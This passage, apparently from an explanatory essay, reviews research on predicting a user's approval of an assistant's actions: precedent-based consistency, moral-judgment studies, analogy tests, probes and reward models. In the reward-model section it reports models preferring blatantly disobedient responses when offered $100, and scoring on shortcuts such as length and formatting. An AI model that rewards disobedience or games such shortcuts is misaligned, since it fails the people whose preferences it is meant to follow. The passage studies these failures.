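A high consistency percentage can mean either that the cases agree or that the model can hardly compare them. In the mushroom data, 23 landmarks (cases whose outcome no other case forces) determine the outcomes of all the rest, so the cases constrain one another heavily and still never conflict. In the phone company data, 6,009 of the 7,010 cases are landmarks, and cases that rarely constrain one another have few chances to conflict. When the researchers used simple correlations to decide which outcome each feature favours, the number of landmarks in this dataset fell to 1,259 and consistency to 59.2%.

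The reoffending data come from people whom COMPAS, a risk-assessment program used in the United States, had scored. A few unusual people cause most of the conflicts. One was a 23-year-old man with 11 previous offences who didn't reoffend. Under the model, nobody who was at lower risk than him on every feature should have reoffended either, but 1,765 such people did. A 49-year-old woman with no previous offences did reoffend, and her case conflicts with those of 2,296 people who didn't. These two people conflict with 4,061 of the 5,400 inconsistent cases.

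Van Woerkom and colleagues point out that one person's reoffending sets no precedent for anybody else's behaviour. They expected judgements of risk to follow precedent more closely than reoffending does. To test this, they reduced the data to age and previous offences and replaced the outcomes with labels from a simple risk rule. The relabelled data were 100% consistent, but a fixed rule applies the same standard every time, which human assessors might not do. None of the seven datasets is a record of one person's approvals, so they don't show how consistent such a record would be.

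Even a sensible person could score badly on consistency. Suppose again that Mara approved all ten purchases at $5, eight out of ten at $50 and five out of ten at $100. Each refusal at $50 conflicts with every approval at $50 or $100, and each refusal at $100 conflicts with every approval at $100. Only the ten $5 purchases conflict with nothing, so her record is 33% consistent, even though she approves steadily fewer purchases as the price rises. This kind of variation affects a weighted vote much less, because one odd decision shifts an average only slightly, whereas under the constraint one hurried approval of an extreme case can contradict every reasonable refusal.

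Consistency also drops when a feature doesn't always favour the same side. The fictional welfare benefit helps pay for visits to a spouse in hospital. Inpatients' spouses qualify only if the hospital is near, and outpatients' spouses only if it is far away, so a greater distance helps some claims and hurts others. In a simplified version of the data, a single refused claim conflicted with every award. When the researchers kept only the features that always favour the same side and relabelled the cases to match, consistency rose to 100%.

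Whether a factor counts for or against a decision can also depend on which other factors are present. Van Woerkom and colleagues quote an example from Prakken and Sartor: rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging, but together they might be a reason to go. For Mara, age favours deleting a newsletter but could count against deleting a family photo. The assistant could handle this by using separate factors, such as "out of date" and "irreplaceable".

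According to van Woerkom and colleagues, the Dutch national police implemented this model of constraint in a system that helps people classify web shops.

### Where factors come from

CATO's factors draw largely on a published statement of American law, and experts wrote the conditions for applying them. Most areas of everyday approval have no such text, so Feng and colleagues' case repositories get their key dimensions from experts. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that nobody can fully predict how a model trained on such a repository will extend its cases to a new one. Horty's models avoid that uncertainty once the factors are fixed, because anyone can check whether past cases require a particular outcome.

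Someone still has to decide which factors are present. Bench-Capon and Atkinson give the example of a company that took some steps to protect its secret. Those steps favour the plaintiff if a court considers them adequate, and the defendant if it doesn't. In common law, precedents also help settle which steps count as adequate. Similarly, if Mara's accountant opens the invoices once every three years, her assistant has to decide whether that counts as relying on them, and the answer could determine the decision.

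The factors can also be learned from judgements. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) introduced COMETH, a system that learns which circumstances change people's moral judgements of an action. They wrote 300 short scenarios with GPT-4's help, 50 for each of six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing and illegal protest. Each of 101 participants read 50 scenarios and answered "blame", "neutral" or "support" for each, so a scenario received about 17 judgements on average.

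COMETH uses a language model to reduce each scenario to its main action, then groups scenarios that share an action. Within each group, it clusters the scenarios by how people's answers were distributed. A scenario joins the nearest cluster if its distribution is close enough, and otherwise starts a new one. If two clusters become similar, COMETH merges them.

Next, a language model looks for factual features that the scenarios in one cluster share and those in others lack. The system learns a weight for each feature, then uses a scenario's features to predict its cluster and that cluster's most common judgement. For euthanasia, the feature "explicit consent only" predicted a cluster that people mostly supported. Applied to Mara, the method would group her refusals and look for features they share, but two refusals would have far too many features in common to show which ones mattered.

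COMETH's predictions matched the majority judgement in about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% for the same language models answering directly. The models were Mistral 7B, Llama 8B and Qwen 80B, all with openly available weights. With three possible answers, random guessing would be right about a third of the time, so the unaided models did no better than chance on average.

That baseline makes the improvement look larger than it may be. COMETH learned from human judgements of such scenarios, while the unaided models had none to learn from. A fairer comparison would give the models some judged examples, or predict each judgement from the most common one in similar scenarios. Morlat and colleagues also report that Llama's unaided score ranged from 41% to 64% depending on the prompt, and the top of that range exceeds COMETH's average. The majority among 17 people can also change with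 a few different participants. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn at night. Ten people supported the farmer, four were neutral and three blamed him.

In the same scenario, COMETH recorded the learned factor "armed attacker" as present, although the stranger is never described as armed. The language model may have inferred that he had a weapon, or the label may have applied to the farmer. The predicted cluster was still correct, so checking accuracy alone would miss the error. In a system that treats factors as binding, a mistaken factor like this could force the wrong decision in later cases.

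COMETH also doesn't make precedents binding. Its features add to or subtract from a score, and enough weak features can outweigh a strong one. A designer could use a similar method to suggest factors, then ask Mara which ones matter and which outcome each one supports before applying Horty's models.

### Language models and significant distinctions

Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested whether language models can work with factors that someone has already identified. They generated pairs of trade secret cases, giving each case four of CATO's factors, and used a program to derive the correct answers from formal rules. Each of the three tests had 253 questions.

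In the first test, the model had to list every distinction between the new case and the precedent. In the second, it was given one distinction and CATO's hierarchy of factors and concerns, and had to determine whether one side could emphasise the distinction and whether the other could downplay it. Suppose the precedent has a factor the new case lacks. A lawyer can downplay its absence if another factor in the new case effectively supports the same concern, and can emphasise it if none does. Both can be possible at once because one factor may bear on several concerns.

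The third test was to find all the significant distinctions, meaning those that one side can emphasise and the other can't downplay. Suppose nobody relies on Mara's invoices, but she needs them for a tax audit. The lack of reliance is a distinction from the lease. If the hierarchy groups reliance and the audit only under harm from losing the record, the other side can downplay the distinction by pointing to the audit, so it isn't significant.

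| Test | Five reasoning models | Qwen3 without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| List all distinctions | 100% | 100% |
| Judge the role of one distinction | 65–92% | 30% |
| Find all significant distinctions | 11–34% | 0% |

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This clearly helped Qwen3, whose reasoning version scored 79% on the second test and 34% on the third.

The third test is harder partly because an answer counts only if the whole set is right. A model that judges each distinction correctly 79% of the time would get four in a row right about 38% of the time, close to Qwen3's 34%. This doesn't explain GPT-5's result, which fell from 92% on the second test to no more than 34% on the third. If its errors were independent and equally likely in both tests, each question would need about 13 distinctions to produce a score that low, but the two cases together have only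 eight factors. GPT-5 apparently also had difficulty combining the steps.

The models also wrote more when they were wrong. On the second test, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens (pieces of text) for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may get stuck in unproductive reasoning. Harder questions could also lead to longer reasoning and more mistakes, so these averages don't show that shorter reasoning would be more accurate.

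All the models in these tests date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. The tests covered only one area of law. They also gave the models ready-made factors, so they don't measure how well a model finds factors in an ordinary description.

Ordinary code can handle the steps that these language models did worst. Zhang and colleagues' program finds the significant distinctions by applying fixed rules, and a few lines of code can check Horty's two conditions. Mara's assistant could use a language model to judge whether the accountant relies on the invoices, then use ordinary code to work out what her past decisions imply. But if the model missed the accountant's reliance on them, the code would correctly apply the rules to the wrong facts, and the lease would no longer force a refusal.

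## Whether language models match wording or structure

A language model can read Mara's request and predict her answer without a mapping, a list of factors or a vote among past cases. Its prediction still depends on some kind of similarity between the request and its training text. It will treat the invoices like the newsletters if wording matters most, or like the lease if relations matter most. Routine requests can't show which matters more, because wording and relations lead to the same prediction.

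Dillion and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, rate the morality of 464 scenarios from psychology studies, ranging from yelling at a server to harming another person. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.95. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues note in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) that the agreement held across ages and genders.

A correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings follow a rising straight line, with 1 as a perfect fit. It can be very high when a test contains only clearly good and clearly bad acts. In Schröder and colleagues' 30 scenarios from this set, for example, people's average ratings all lay well away from neutral. A program that answered +1 for the 16 acts people approved of and −1 for the other 14 would have correlated at 0.99 with those averages. A high correlation on such a test shows that a model can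 tell rescuing a kitten from executing surrendering soldiers, but not how it does so.

### Thirty reworded scenarios

Schröder and colleagues rewrote each of the 30 scenarios to change its meaning while keeping most of its words. In one, "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "to shave him". They had 374 people in the United States rate either the original or the reworded set from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). They gave four language models the same instructions, which warned that strange wording was not an error, along with some examples of rated scenarios.

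People's average rating for cutting off the elder's beard rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while the rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. When a campaign to release "wrongfully" convicted prisoners became one to release "rightfully" convicted prisoners, people's average fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while the model's rating fell only from 3.86 to 3.81.

| Rater | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, reworded items | Average change in rating |
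|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| CENTAUR | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

CENTAUR is a version of Llama 3.1 that its developers trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. They aimed to predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. The extra training made no visible difference here.

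The drop from 0.99 exaggerates the failure, because the original test was easy. A better comparison is the correlation of 0.54 that a program would get by ignoring the rewording and repeating people's ratings of the original scenarios. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini did no better. Llama and CENTAUR did slightly better, though with 30 scenarios the difference could be chance. Their ratings changed more than the other two models' ratings did, but often on different scenarios from the ones where people's ratings changed. GPT-4o-mini's rating kept the same sign for all 30 scenarios, while people's average rating changed sign on eight.

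Several of the new scenarios are very odd. In one, a person closes the lift door on "an elderly mosquito", and in another, someone rescues a tree from an injured kitten. People disagreed more about the reworded items, with the typical standard deviation rising from 1.6 to 2.2 points. That would make one person's rating harder to predict, but it doesn't explain the models' errors about the average, because roughly 187 people rated each item and the sampling error in the average is only about 0.16 points.

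People may also have missed some of the changes. When "cross" a busy intersection was changed to "into a busy intersection", helping a man in a wheelchair still got an average rating of 1.76. Some participants probably read the sentence they expected. A model could similarly have treated "shave" as a typing error, despite the warning. Correcting typing errors is usually helpful, but it would be a mistake in cases like these.

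The researchers also chose the rewordings to expose a weakness, so the results don't show how often ordinary requests would cause the same error. Each of the four models was released in 2024 or earlier, or builds on one that was, and two were small or already dated. No one seems to have repeated the test on models released in 2026, so we can't tell whether current models would make the beard mistake.

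More recent work has found the opposite problem, that verdicts change too easily. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on edited moral scenarios. Shifts in perspective changed the verdict in 21–27% of cases, while edits meant to push the verdict in a particular direction changed it in only 9–12%. A judgement based on the facts should mostly stay the same if someone else tells the story without changing them. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* describes a similar problem with simulated survey respondents, where small changes in prompt format could dramatically alter the results.

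### The same verdict with different motives

A model can also agree with people about an action while attributing quite different motives to the person who took it. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) compared five models with two groups of people. Each rated the moral character and possible motives of a doctor who knew about fraudulent billing and either stayed silent or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Ratings ran from 1 to 6. The table shows how they changed when the doctor reported the fraud instead of staying silent, with human ratings from the first group of 125 people.

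| Rating of the doctor | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wish to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

Like people, all five models rated the doctor's character higher for reporting. But people suspected more hostility in a doctor who reported, and didn't see a greater wish to help. Every model rated the doctor's wish to help higher for reporting, and the models' ratings of hostility showed little or no consistent increase.

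Here too, some of the disagreement did not show up in the correlation. Llama 3.1 8B's average character ratings across the four situations correlated at 0.92 with people's, but the model rated the doctor who stayed silent almost the same as the one who went to the newspaper (4.09 and 4.08).

These differences would matter if someone extended the judgement to a doctor who reports a fraud mainly to ruin a rival. People who saw more hostility also tended to rate the doctor's character lower. This link was weaker in four of the five models, so their approval might carry over to the spiteful doctor more readily than people's would. The evidence for the weaker link is limited because many model ratings were at the top of the scale, which can make associations look smaller. Wu and Dreher also warn that associations between ratings don't show how people or models reached a judgement.

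### Delphi and its critics

Training a model directly on human judgements might make it more sensitive to small changes of meaning. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) made an early large attempt at this by training a language model, Delphi, on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of everyday situations. On unseen examples from the same collection, Delphi gave the correct judgement 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general model without this training.

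The researchers also showed how Delphi responded when they added a few words to a situation. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. It rated throwing a ball as okay, throwing a metal ball as dangerous, and throwing a meatball as rude. Adding up good and bad words wouldn't produce the bear answers, because saving a child and pleasing a child both sound good, but only saving a child justifies killing the bear.

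We would hope for these answers from a model that follows meaning, and they contrast sharply with GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the elder's beard. But the researchers selected them as illustrations, so they don't show how often Delphi got such changes right. The 92.8% is a proper measurement, but it comes from unseen examples with the same sources as the training data. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, point out that three of Delphi's five source datasets come largely or wholly from one Reddit forum, and that one of the three builds on another. Many test examples may therefore have closely resembled training examples, in which case Delphi could often have answered correctly by matching wording.

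Talat and colleagues also object that the data mix different kinds of judgement. Delphi's answer to "Drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy" was "It's bad", a judgement about health rather than morality. Its answer to "Drinking coffee if you're Mormon" was "you shouldn't", which presumably reflects a religious rule. A model trained on such labels learns that something is bad but not in what sense, and the sense determines which new cases are similar. For example, someone who thinks drinking soy milk is bad because she is allergic to it has no reason to object when a guest drinks it.

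Their deeper objection is to averaging. The average of many people's guesses at an ox's weight can be very accurate because the ox has a definite weight. Talat and colleagues argue that morality has no comparable fact to measure and that people work it out through debate, so the majority view at one moment can't determine what is right. But they accept that a well-trained model could reproduce the answers a poll of the same population would give. Predicting approval requires only that ability, at least for cases like those in the data.

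They add that a system which issues moral judgements also prescribes them, whatever its designers call it, and leaves nobody clearly accountable. This objection applies more to software that acts on a forecast than to a forecast that people read. If Mara's assistant deleted her invoices because most people would approve, it would be treating other people's opinions as her permission.

When Jiang and colleagues revised their paper, they added a discussion of counterarguments, including whether generating ethical judgements reinforces norms. They present Delphi as a description of what people judge and as only one part of machine ethics. Following the philosopher John Rawls, they say such a bottom-up model needs top-down constraints, because justice sometimes requires people to reject widely held beliefs. According to Schröder and colleagues, the Delphi team reported in 2025 that the system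 substantially outperformed general models such as GPT-4 and adjusted to subtle changes in context. The team also acknowledged biases inherited from the training data and recommended combining language models with explicit representations of moral theory. Adding moral theory addresses the concern about relying on majority opinion, but someone still has to choose which theory to use.

### Stories that separate structure from wording

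Moral ratings don't test whether a model could find the lease among Mara's records. *ARN* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) is a more direct test, and it supplied the longer stories that Khojasteh and colleagues later used to test YARN.

The researchers describe each story by its characters, their relationships, actions and goals, its location, and the proverb it illustrates. Two stories are analogous if they illustrate the same proverb, such as "no pain, no gain". They are near if they share many of the other elements and far if they share few. Wrong answers can also be near or far, and the question type closest to Mara's problem pairs a far analogy with a near wrong answer.

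All the models could largely recognise near analogies. On far analogies, even the largest struggled without worked examples. GPT-4 scored below chance, which suggests that something misled it, probably the surface features shared with the wrong story. Worked examples and prompts to reason step by step helped, but the best model still scored only about halfway between random guessing and human performance.

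Newer models do much better on the same stories. In *When Models Know More Than They Say* (April 2026), McGovern, Craig and colleagues had models score 20 candidate stories on how closely each paralleled a given story. Guessing would rank a true analogy above a false one 50% of the time. Two small Llama models did so 49% and 45% of the time, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both did so 89% of the time.

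This is evidence against the strongest reading of Schröder and colleagues' argument. They argue that because models learn from sequences of text, we should expect them to generalise to similar text and not to similar meaning. But training on text doesn't rule out generalising to similar meaning, even if it doesn't guarantee it, and the larger models clearly used more than shared vocabulary. However, the 89% combines near and far analogies, so it could hide a weakness on the type of question closest to Mara's. The stories have also been public since 2023, so the newer models may have trained on them. A shared proverb is also a looser connection than the shared causes and effects that a structure-mapping engine requires.

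### The dispute over emergent analogical reasoning

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) reported that GPT-3 could solve analogies involving words, letter strings, grids of digits and stories without training on those tasks, often as well as people or better. But Inani, Kabra and colleagues (2025) note in *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* that GPT-3 was noticeably less accurate than people on the stories, and had more trouble when the stories came from different domains.

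Lewis and Mitchell challenged the wider claim in 2024 by changing details that shouldn't affect the answer. On the story task, GPT-4 was right 89% of the time when the correct story came first but only 61% when it came second, while the order made no difference to people. Paraphrasing the correct story to make it look less like the original lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 86% to 72%, and people's from 78% to 70%. People therefore also relied on wording to some extent, though their accuracy fell less than GPT-4's.

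Inani and colleagues returned to the story task with newer models, using 18 problems from the 1993 experiments by Gentner and colleagues. Each problem has a source story and two possible matches. In one source story, a teacher sets fire to the principal's office because he raised his own salary and refused to raise hers. Both possible matches are about a sailor who wants leave and attacks his captain's cabin. In the true analogy, the sailor attacks after the captain takes a holiday and denies one to the crew. In the false one, the sailor attacks first out of impatience, and the captain's announcement comes afterwards. The two matches have nearly identical characters and events but differ in what causes what.

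| Solver | Direct question | With hints the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| People | 85% | |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85% | 92% |

The larger models matched or nearly matched people on the direct question. The researchers put the true analogy first in half of the trials to balance out order effects. But a much simpler method got 78% of the problems right without explicitly matching causes. It used BERT, an older language model, to turn each story into a vector, and chose the match with the higher cosine similarity. Some of the problems must therefore contain clues that a general measure of textual similarity can detect, so high accuracy on them is weaker evidence of structural matching than it seems.

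The models also found different problems difficult from those people did. If people and models solve analogies in the same way, they should tend to fail on the same ones. Only GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, when asked the direct question, correlated significantly with people's across problems (0.53). This was one of eight tests, and the result would not stay significant after correcting for multiple tests. With so few problems and the best models making few mistakes, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Still, it gives no reason to assume that a model with human-level accuracy will make human-like mistakes.

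The hints raised accuracy for all four models. Each model first wrote advice on what to look for in the three stories, then answered using that advice. In its hint for the teacher example, the model identified the revenge motive and noted that the false analogy's events happened in the wrong order, so it had done most of the comparison before the final question. The published template for writing hints also lists the true analogy first, so a preference for the first option, like the one Lewis and Mitchell found in GPT-4, might have contributed to the gain.

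Jin and colleagues (2022) also tried to guide models through the steps of human moral reasoning, using MoralExceptQA, a set of cases about when people allow exceptions to rules. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) cites their work as evidence that models fail to apply rules flexibly in new contexts. It also lists circumstances that can change human judgements, such as how close the people involved are to each other and how directly someone acts. A prompt could name these circumstances for a model to check, but this helps only if the designer already knows which ones matter. For example, a prompt could tell Mara's assistant to ask who relies on a file and whether other copies exist before predicting what she would decide.

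### Relations inside the model

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model failed to identify the relation or identified it but didn't apply it. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) examined the internal processing of three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used analogies such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They kept only analogies for which the model could supply both facts but couldn't find the answer without the first pair.

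A language model processes text in successive layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every word or part of a word. Lee and colleagues blocked the final position from using information from earlier positions to see which ones mattered. The positions of "Jane Austen" and "1984" did, mainly in the middle and upper layers. They then had the model convert the numbers at those positions into words. Facts about the individual author and book appeared whether the answer was right or wrong, but the relation "author of" appeared much less often when the model answered incorrectly.

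The researchers tested in two ways whether the missing relation caused the errors. Replacing the first pair with one from an analogy the model had solved corrected 32–38% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. For the remaining errors, they copied the numbers for the second item, such as "Jane Austen", to the position of the word "as", which links the two pairs. This corrected 26–38% of them, which suggests that a model can have the relation available and still not use it for the new pair. The figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers report the combination of layers that worked best. Together, the two interventions left 38–50% of the original errors uncorrected.

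Lee and colleagues cite research suggesting that people, by contrast, find it hard to extract the relation but fairly easy to apply it once they have it. The tumour experiments also suggest this, since many more people solved the problem once they knew the army story might be relevant. Reminding a model of a relevant precedent may therefore help less than reminding a person.

Lee and colleagues measured how many words in two stories were each other's closest match inside the model. In one example, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". When a model correctly chose the analogous story over one that shared the original's nouns, the original had more of these mutual matches with the analogous story. When the model chose wrongly, the original matched the story with the shared nouns better in most layers. This fits the idea that similar wording leads models to choose the wrong precedent,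 although the matches don't show whether the models also preserved the relations between the words.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal numbers whether a pair of stories was analogous or only similar in wording. It was right about 83% of the time on numbers from the middle layers, where guessing would give 50%. They interpret this as evidence that the model represents analogical structure. But the similar-looking stories all shared nouns with the original, and the analogous ones mostly didn't. The probe could have separated them by detecting shared nouns, without any information about structure.

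McGovern and colleagues compared probes with ordinary prompts. On ARN stories, probes of small Llama models ranked the analogies about as poorly as the models did when prompted, with scores near 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when the task was to find parallel phrases in Latin sermons by Augustine, a probe scored 0.93, while the same model scored only 0.18 when prompted. They conclude that the model contained knowledge that prompting failed to bring out.

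That conclusion is doubtful because a method that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98. Parallel phrases usually occur close together, so the probe may have detected their position instead of their structure. The prompts, by contrast, listed the candidates in random order to remove this clue. Even if a probe finds relational information, the model may not use it to answer.

A designer can test how a model responds to wording and structure without looking inside it. The test needs some pairs of requests that differ only in wording and others that differ only in a relation that matters to the decision. Four invented requests would be enough to start testing Mara's assistant.

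| Request | Situation | Mara's likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Delete 40 old invoices" | Only copies, and the accountant relies on them | Refuse |
| "Clear out those bills from years ago" | Only copies, and the accountant relies on them | Refuse |
| "Delete 40 old invoices" | The accountant has copies | Approve |
| "Clear out those bills from years ago" | The accountant has copies | Approve |

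If the prediction changes between the first two requests, the wording has too much influence. If it stays the same between the first and third, the model has missed the relation, as GPT-4o-mini seems to have done with the elder's beard. Both comparisons are necessary because a model that refuses everything passes the first, and one that reverses its answer after any edit passes the second.

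## Trained models of approval on new kinds of cases

A designer can also give those four requests to a model trained on recorded judgements. Most such models are reward models, which score a possible output by how much people would prefer it. Developers have trained reward models on far more judgements than one person could read, so these models provide much of the evidence on how learned predictions of approval carry over to unfamiliar cases.

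### From comparisons to a score

Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where an annotator has picked the better one. Mara's prompt might be "Clear some space in my inbox", and she might choose a plan to archive the invoices over a plan to delete them.

The model gives each response y to a prompt x a score, r(x, y). A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first response:

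P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal scores give 50%. If archiving scores 2 and deleting scores 0.5, the difference of 1.5 gives an 82% chance that Mara picks archiving.

Training fits the scores to the recorded choices. Each pair contributes a loss of −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), and the software adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. With the scores above, the loss is 0.20 if Mara chose archiving and 1.70 if she chose deletion, so a choice with a low predicted probability changes the parameters more.

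The comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, because adding a constant to every score for that prompt fits them equally well, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues note in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). The scores can therefore rank Mara's two plans without showing whether she would accept either. A designer who needs a yes or no could include "do nothing" among the responses Mara compares.

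### Why no single precedent explains the score

A typical reward model is a language model with a small addition at the end. The language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, h, and the addition multiplies these by learned weights, u, and sums the results, so r = u·h. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derive how training on one pair changes the score of some other case. If only the weights u change, then

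change in r(new) = η g · h(new)·(h(chosen) − h(rejected)),

where η is the size of the training step and g is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. The new case's score rises if its numbers align better with the chosen response than with the rejected one. Every pair can move every score in this way, much as every record votes in a similarity-weighted average.

Two of Mara's decisions show the blending. Each action is described by two numbers. The first is 1 if the action gets rid of something, and the second is 1 if someone else loses by it. Deleting the newsletters is (1, 0), throwing out the lease and deleting the invoices are both (1, 1), and keeping things is (0, 0). Mara preferred deleting the newsletters to keeping them, and keeping the lease to throwing it out. With enough training on these two pairs, the weights approach the ratio 1 to −2. On that scale,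 deleting the newsletters scores 1 and deleting the invoices scores −1, below the 0 for keeping them. The newsletter decision contributes +3 to the invoice score, and the lease decision contributes −4.

Anyone can do this sum with two pairs, but real training sets contain many thousands. Training usually changes the language model's numbers as well, so an early pair's contribution shifts as later ones arrive. Mara couldn't look up the decision behind a score, dispute it or withdraw it. To change her policy, she would have to train the model further, whereas moderators using the library that Lu and colleagues designed can relabel a few cases. The model also scores every input without listing retrieved cases, so she couldn't tell when no past case was close to the new one.

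A trained model doesn't need to search past cases when it predicts, and it can extend a pattern beyond them. If Mara approves less often as prices rise, the model's score can keep falling past the highest recorded price, unlike a weighted average of her past judgements. This improves predictions only if her judgements continue to follow that trend at higher prices.

### When the new cases differ

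A reward model can rank familiar cases well but fail under distribution shift, when people apply it to kinds of cases that differ from those it was trained on. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two forms. In a prompt shift, the requests change, for instance from e-mail to contracts. In a response shift, the requests stay the same but a different system writes the responses, as would happen to Mara if a newer assistant proposed plans nobody had thought of before.

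Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) ran an early broad test in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They built 69 distribution shifts and tested reward models made from LLaMA, a language model now several generations old. Some shifts were simply large, such as training on Python programming problems and testing on American history questions. On that shift, the biggest model picked the better answer 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

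The models did much worse on other shifts, which separated following instructions from things that usually accompany it. After ordinary training, they preferred blatantly disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying, and they chose accurate answers even when the instructions asked for inaccurate ones. Larger models did better on the large shifts but, on average, not on these. Good transfer from programming to history therefore didn't mean that the models had learned to judge whether a response followed instructions.

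Clymer and colleagues found that the models favoured text with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model can easily predict. They compared the largest reward model with a rule that always picks the more predictable response, without any training on preferences. The reward model agreed with the rule on 70% of the test items, more often than it chose the right response (66%).

The models may not have learned to use predictability itself as a cue. If they had, those trained on data where the cue worked best should have relied on it most, but that relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.2). Clymer and colleagues suggest that models more easily learn features common in their original training text, such as an agreeable manner, though they consider their evidence for this weak.

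They then gathered 15 varied and difficult shifts into the GENIES benchmark and compared seven ways of adapting a model. Even the best was close to random guessing or worse on 6 of the 15. They had chosen shifts on which standard training did badly, so that figure is not a good estimate of how often models fail in everyday use. The benchmark also showed that a test on familiar kinds of cases can favour a method that does worse on new ones. When the training and test cases were of the same kind, standard training reached 94%, while the method that did best on the shifts reached 86%.

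Newer models still have trouble when the standard for a good answer changes. In *RMGAP* (May 2026), Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models on 1,097 instances. Each instance has four responses to one task, written in different styles, and a set of prompts, each of which fits only one response. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. Each prompt comes in three phrasings.

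| Model | Suitable response picked from four | Suitable response picked from two | Same ranking for all three phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 50% | 0.2% |
| Best trained scoring model (Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B) | 49.16% | 69.97% | 57.95% |
| Large language model asked to rank (Qwen3-235B) | 49.27% | 69.77% | 16.34% |

The most accurate model scored 49.27%, about twice the chance level, but was still wrong about half the time. The large language model usually changed its ranking when the prompt was reworded without changing its meaning (last column), a difference that accuracy doesn't capture. This measure is strict, since swapping two unsuitable responses also counts as a change.

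Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and people checked only a fifth of the instances, so some of the apparent errors could be mistakes in the answer key. The suitable response also differs from the others mainly in style, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model would notice that an accountant needs the invoices. The result is more relevant to personal preferences. A model that has learned what people generally like may not adjust properly when a prompt describes what a particular user wants.

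### Rewards implied by a language model

Developers can also train a chatbot on preferences without building a reward model first. In direct preference optimization (DPO), training makes the chatbot more likely to write the chosen response than the rejected one. The result can still score responses, because it implies a reward of

r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the probability of the response after training, π₀ is its probability before training, and β is a constant. A response scores highly if training made it more likely.

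Explicit and implicit models can be trained on the same data with the same loss. Lin and colleagues found them about equally accurate on familiar data, but the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the tests on other datasets. The implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. In RMGAP, the explicit model also did better: a Llama model with a separate score picked the suitable response 39.26% of the time, compared with 31.07% for the DPO version.

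Razin and colleagues attributed much of the gap to wording. They trained both kinds of model to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed, using four fixed phrasings of each. Both models were right every time on those phrasings. On paraphrases, the explicit model was still right every time, but the implicit model was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit model nearly always preferred disagreement when the wording was new.

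This happens because an implicit reward depends on the probability of particular words. Raising the probability of one phrase can lower the probability of another that would fit in the same place, even if both mean the same thing. An explicit score depends on the model's internal numbers, which can be similar for differently worded responses. Schröder and colleagues observed the reverse failure, in which ratings hardly moved although the meaning had changed.

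The implicit model sometimes does as well as the explicit model or better, as it did when Razin and colleagues trained on general chat and tested on mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, found it weaker even when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles. The kind of shift matters, but the two studies don't agree on how.

### Length, format and other shortcuts

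A shortcut is a feature that predicts people's choices in the training data but isn't what they care about. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists several for reward models: the length of a response, the number of paragraphs, words repeated from the question, exclamation marks and bold type. Length is hard to dismiss during training because longer answers often do contain more useful information, but it is an unreliable guide after training.

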